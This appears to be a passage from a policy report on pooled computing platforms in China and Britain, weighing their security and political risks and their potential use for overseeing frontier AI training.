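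A central database is also an attractive target. Heim and colleagues judge that good commercial security can stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a skilled, government-backed team. More pooling increases the possible damage. Someone who breaks into a monitoring system can steal customer records, while someone who takes over a scheduler may be able to stop or redirect jobs at many centres. Keeping detailed records at each centre and sending only summaries upwards reduces the risk to customer records but does not protect against a scheduler takeover, which is a reason to let owners override the scheduler.

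The political objection is harder to answer. An authority that decides who gets computing power could favour well-connected companies or deny machines to its critics. Foreign customers also worry about government access to their data. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services when asked, and that in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The usual safeguards are published criteria, a right of appeal and limits on what officials may do with the data. Britain also uses random draws for some research awards, which leaves officials less room for favouritism. These safeguards depend on courts or other bodies that can overrule the authority, so they achieve little in countries without such bodies.

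Critics can also say that monitoring burdens honest customers while the people it is meant to catch get their compute elsewhere. Supporters can reply that few organisations have enough chips to train frontier models, so a regulator can concentrate on those organisations even without complete records. That holds only if the regulator covers companies' own clusters, where China's coverage is least certain.

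Some dangerous models need so little computing that no platform would notice them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, with fewer than 10^23 operations, which about 100 H100s could do in a month. Sastry and colleagues also describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that computing rules cannot deal with such cases and that governments need other measures. Better algorithms will make these cases more common, because each year a given level of ability takes less computing, although the most capable models may continue to need more.

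### Industrial planning and AI safety

There seems to be no public evidence that any government has used a pooled platform to oversee AI safety, whether by finding a risky training run, checking that a developer had tested a model or stopping an unsafe one. The published purposes of the Chinese platforms are industrial. Xiamen's document gives its aim as centralised management of computing resources, and MIIT's plan says monitoring data will allow "whole-process management" of the computing market.

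The plan gives each regional node a system for monitoring *anquan* in computing operations. This Chinese word can mislead because it can mean either safety or security. The system collects business data, and a separate system handles cybersecurity. The plan does not mention dangerous abilities in AI models.

Research pools are more closely connected to safety because they can provide computing power for safety research. For example, the British pool supplied machines to safety researchers for the UK AI Security Institute's data-poisoning study, but it did not supervise other people's models.

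A system like Xiamen's already does much of the technical work needed for supervision. Heim and colleagues outline a procedure in which a provider identifies the clusters large enough for frontier training, verifies who is using them, asks customers to declare what they are running and compares the declarations with the readings. Xiamen would need to add a size threshold, a code for model training and a way to combine a customer's use across cities. It would also need a rule for cases where a declaration and the readings disagree, and staff who can judge whether the model is dangerous.
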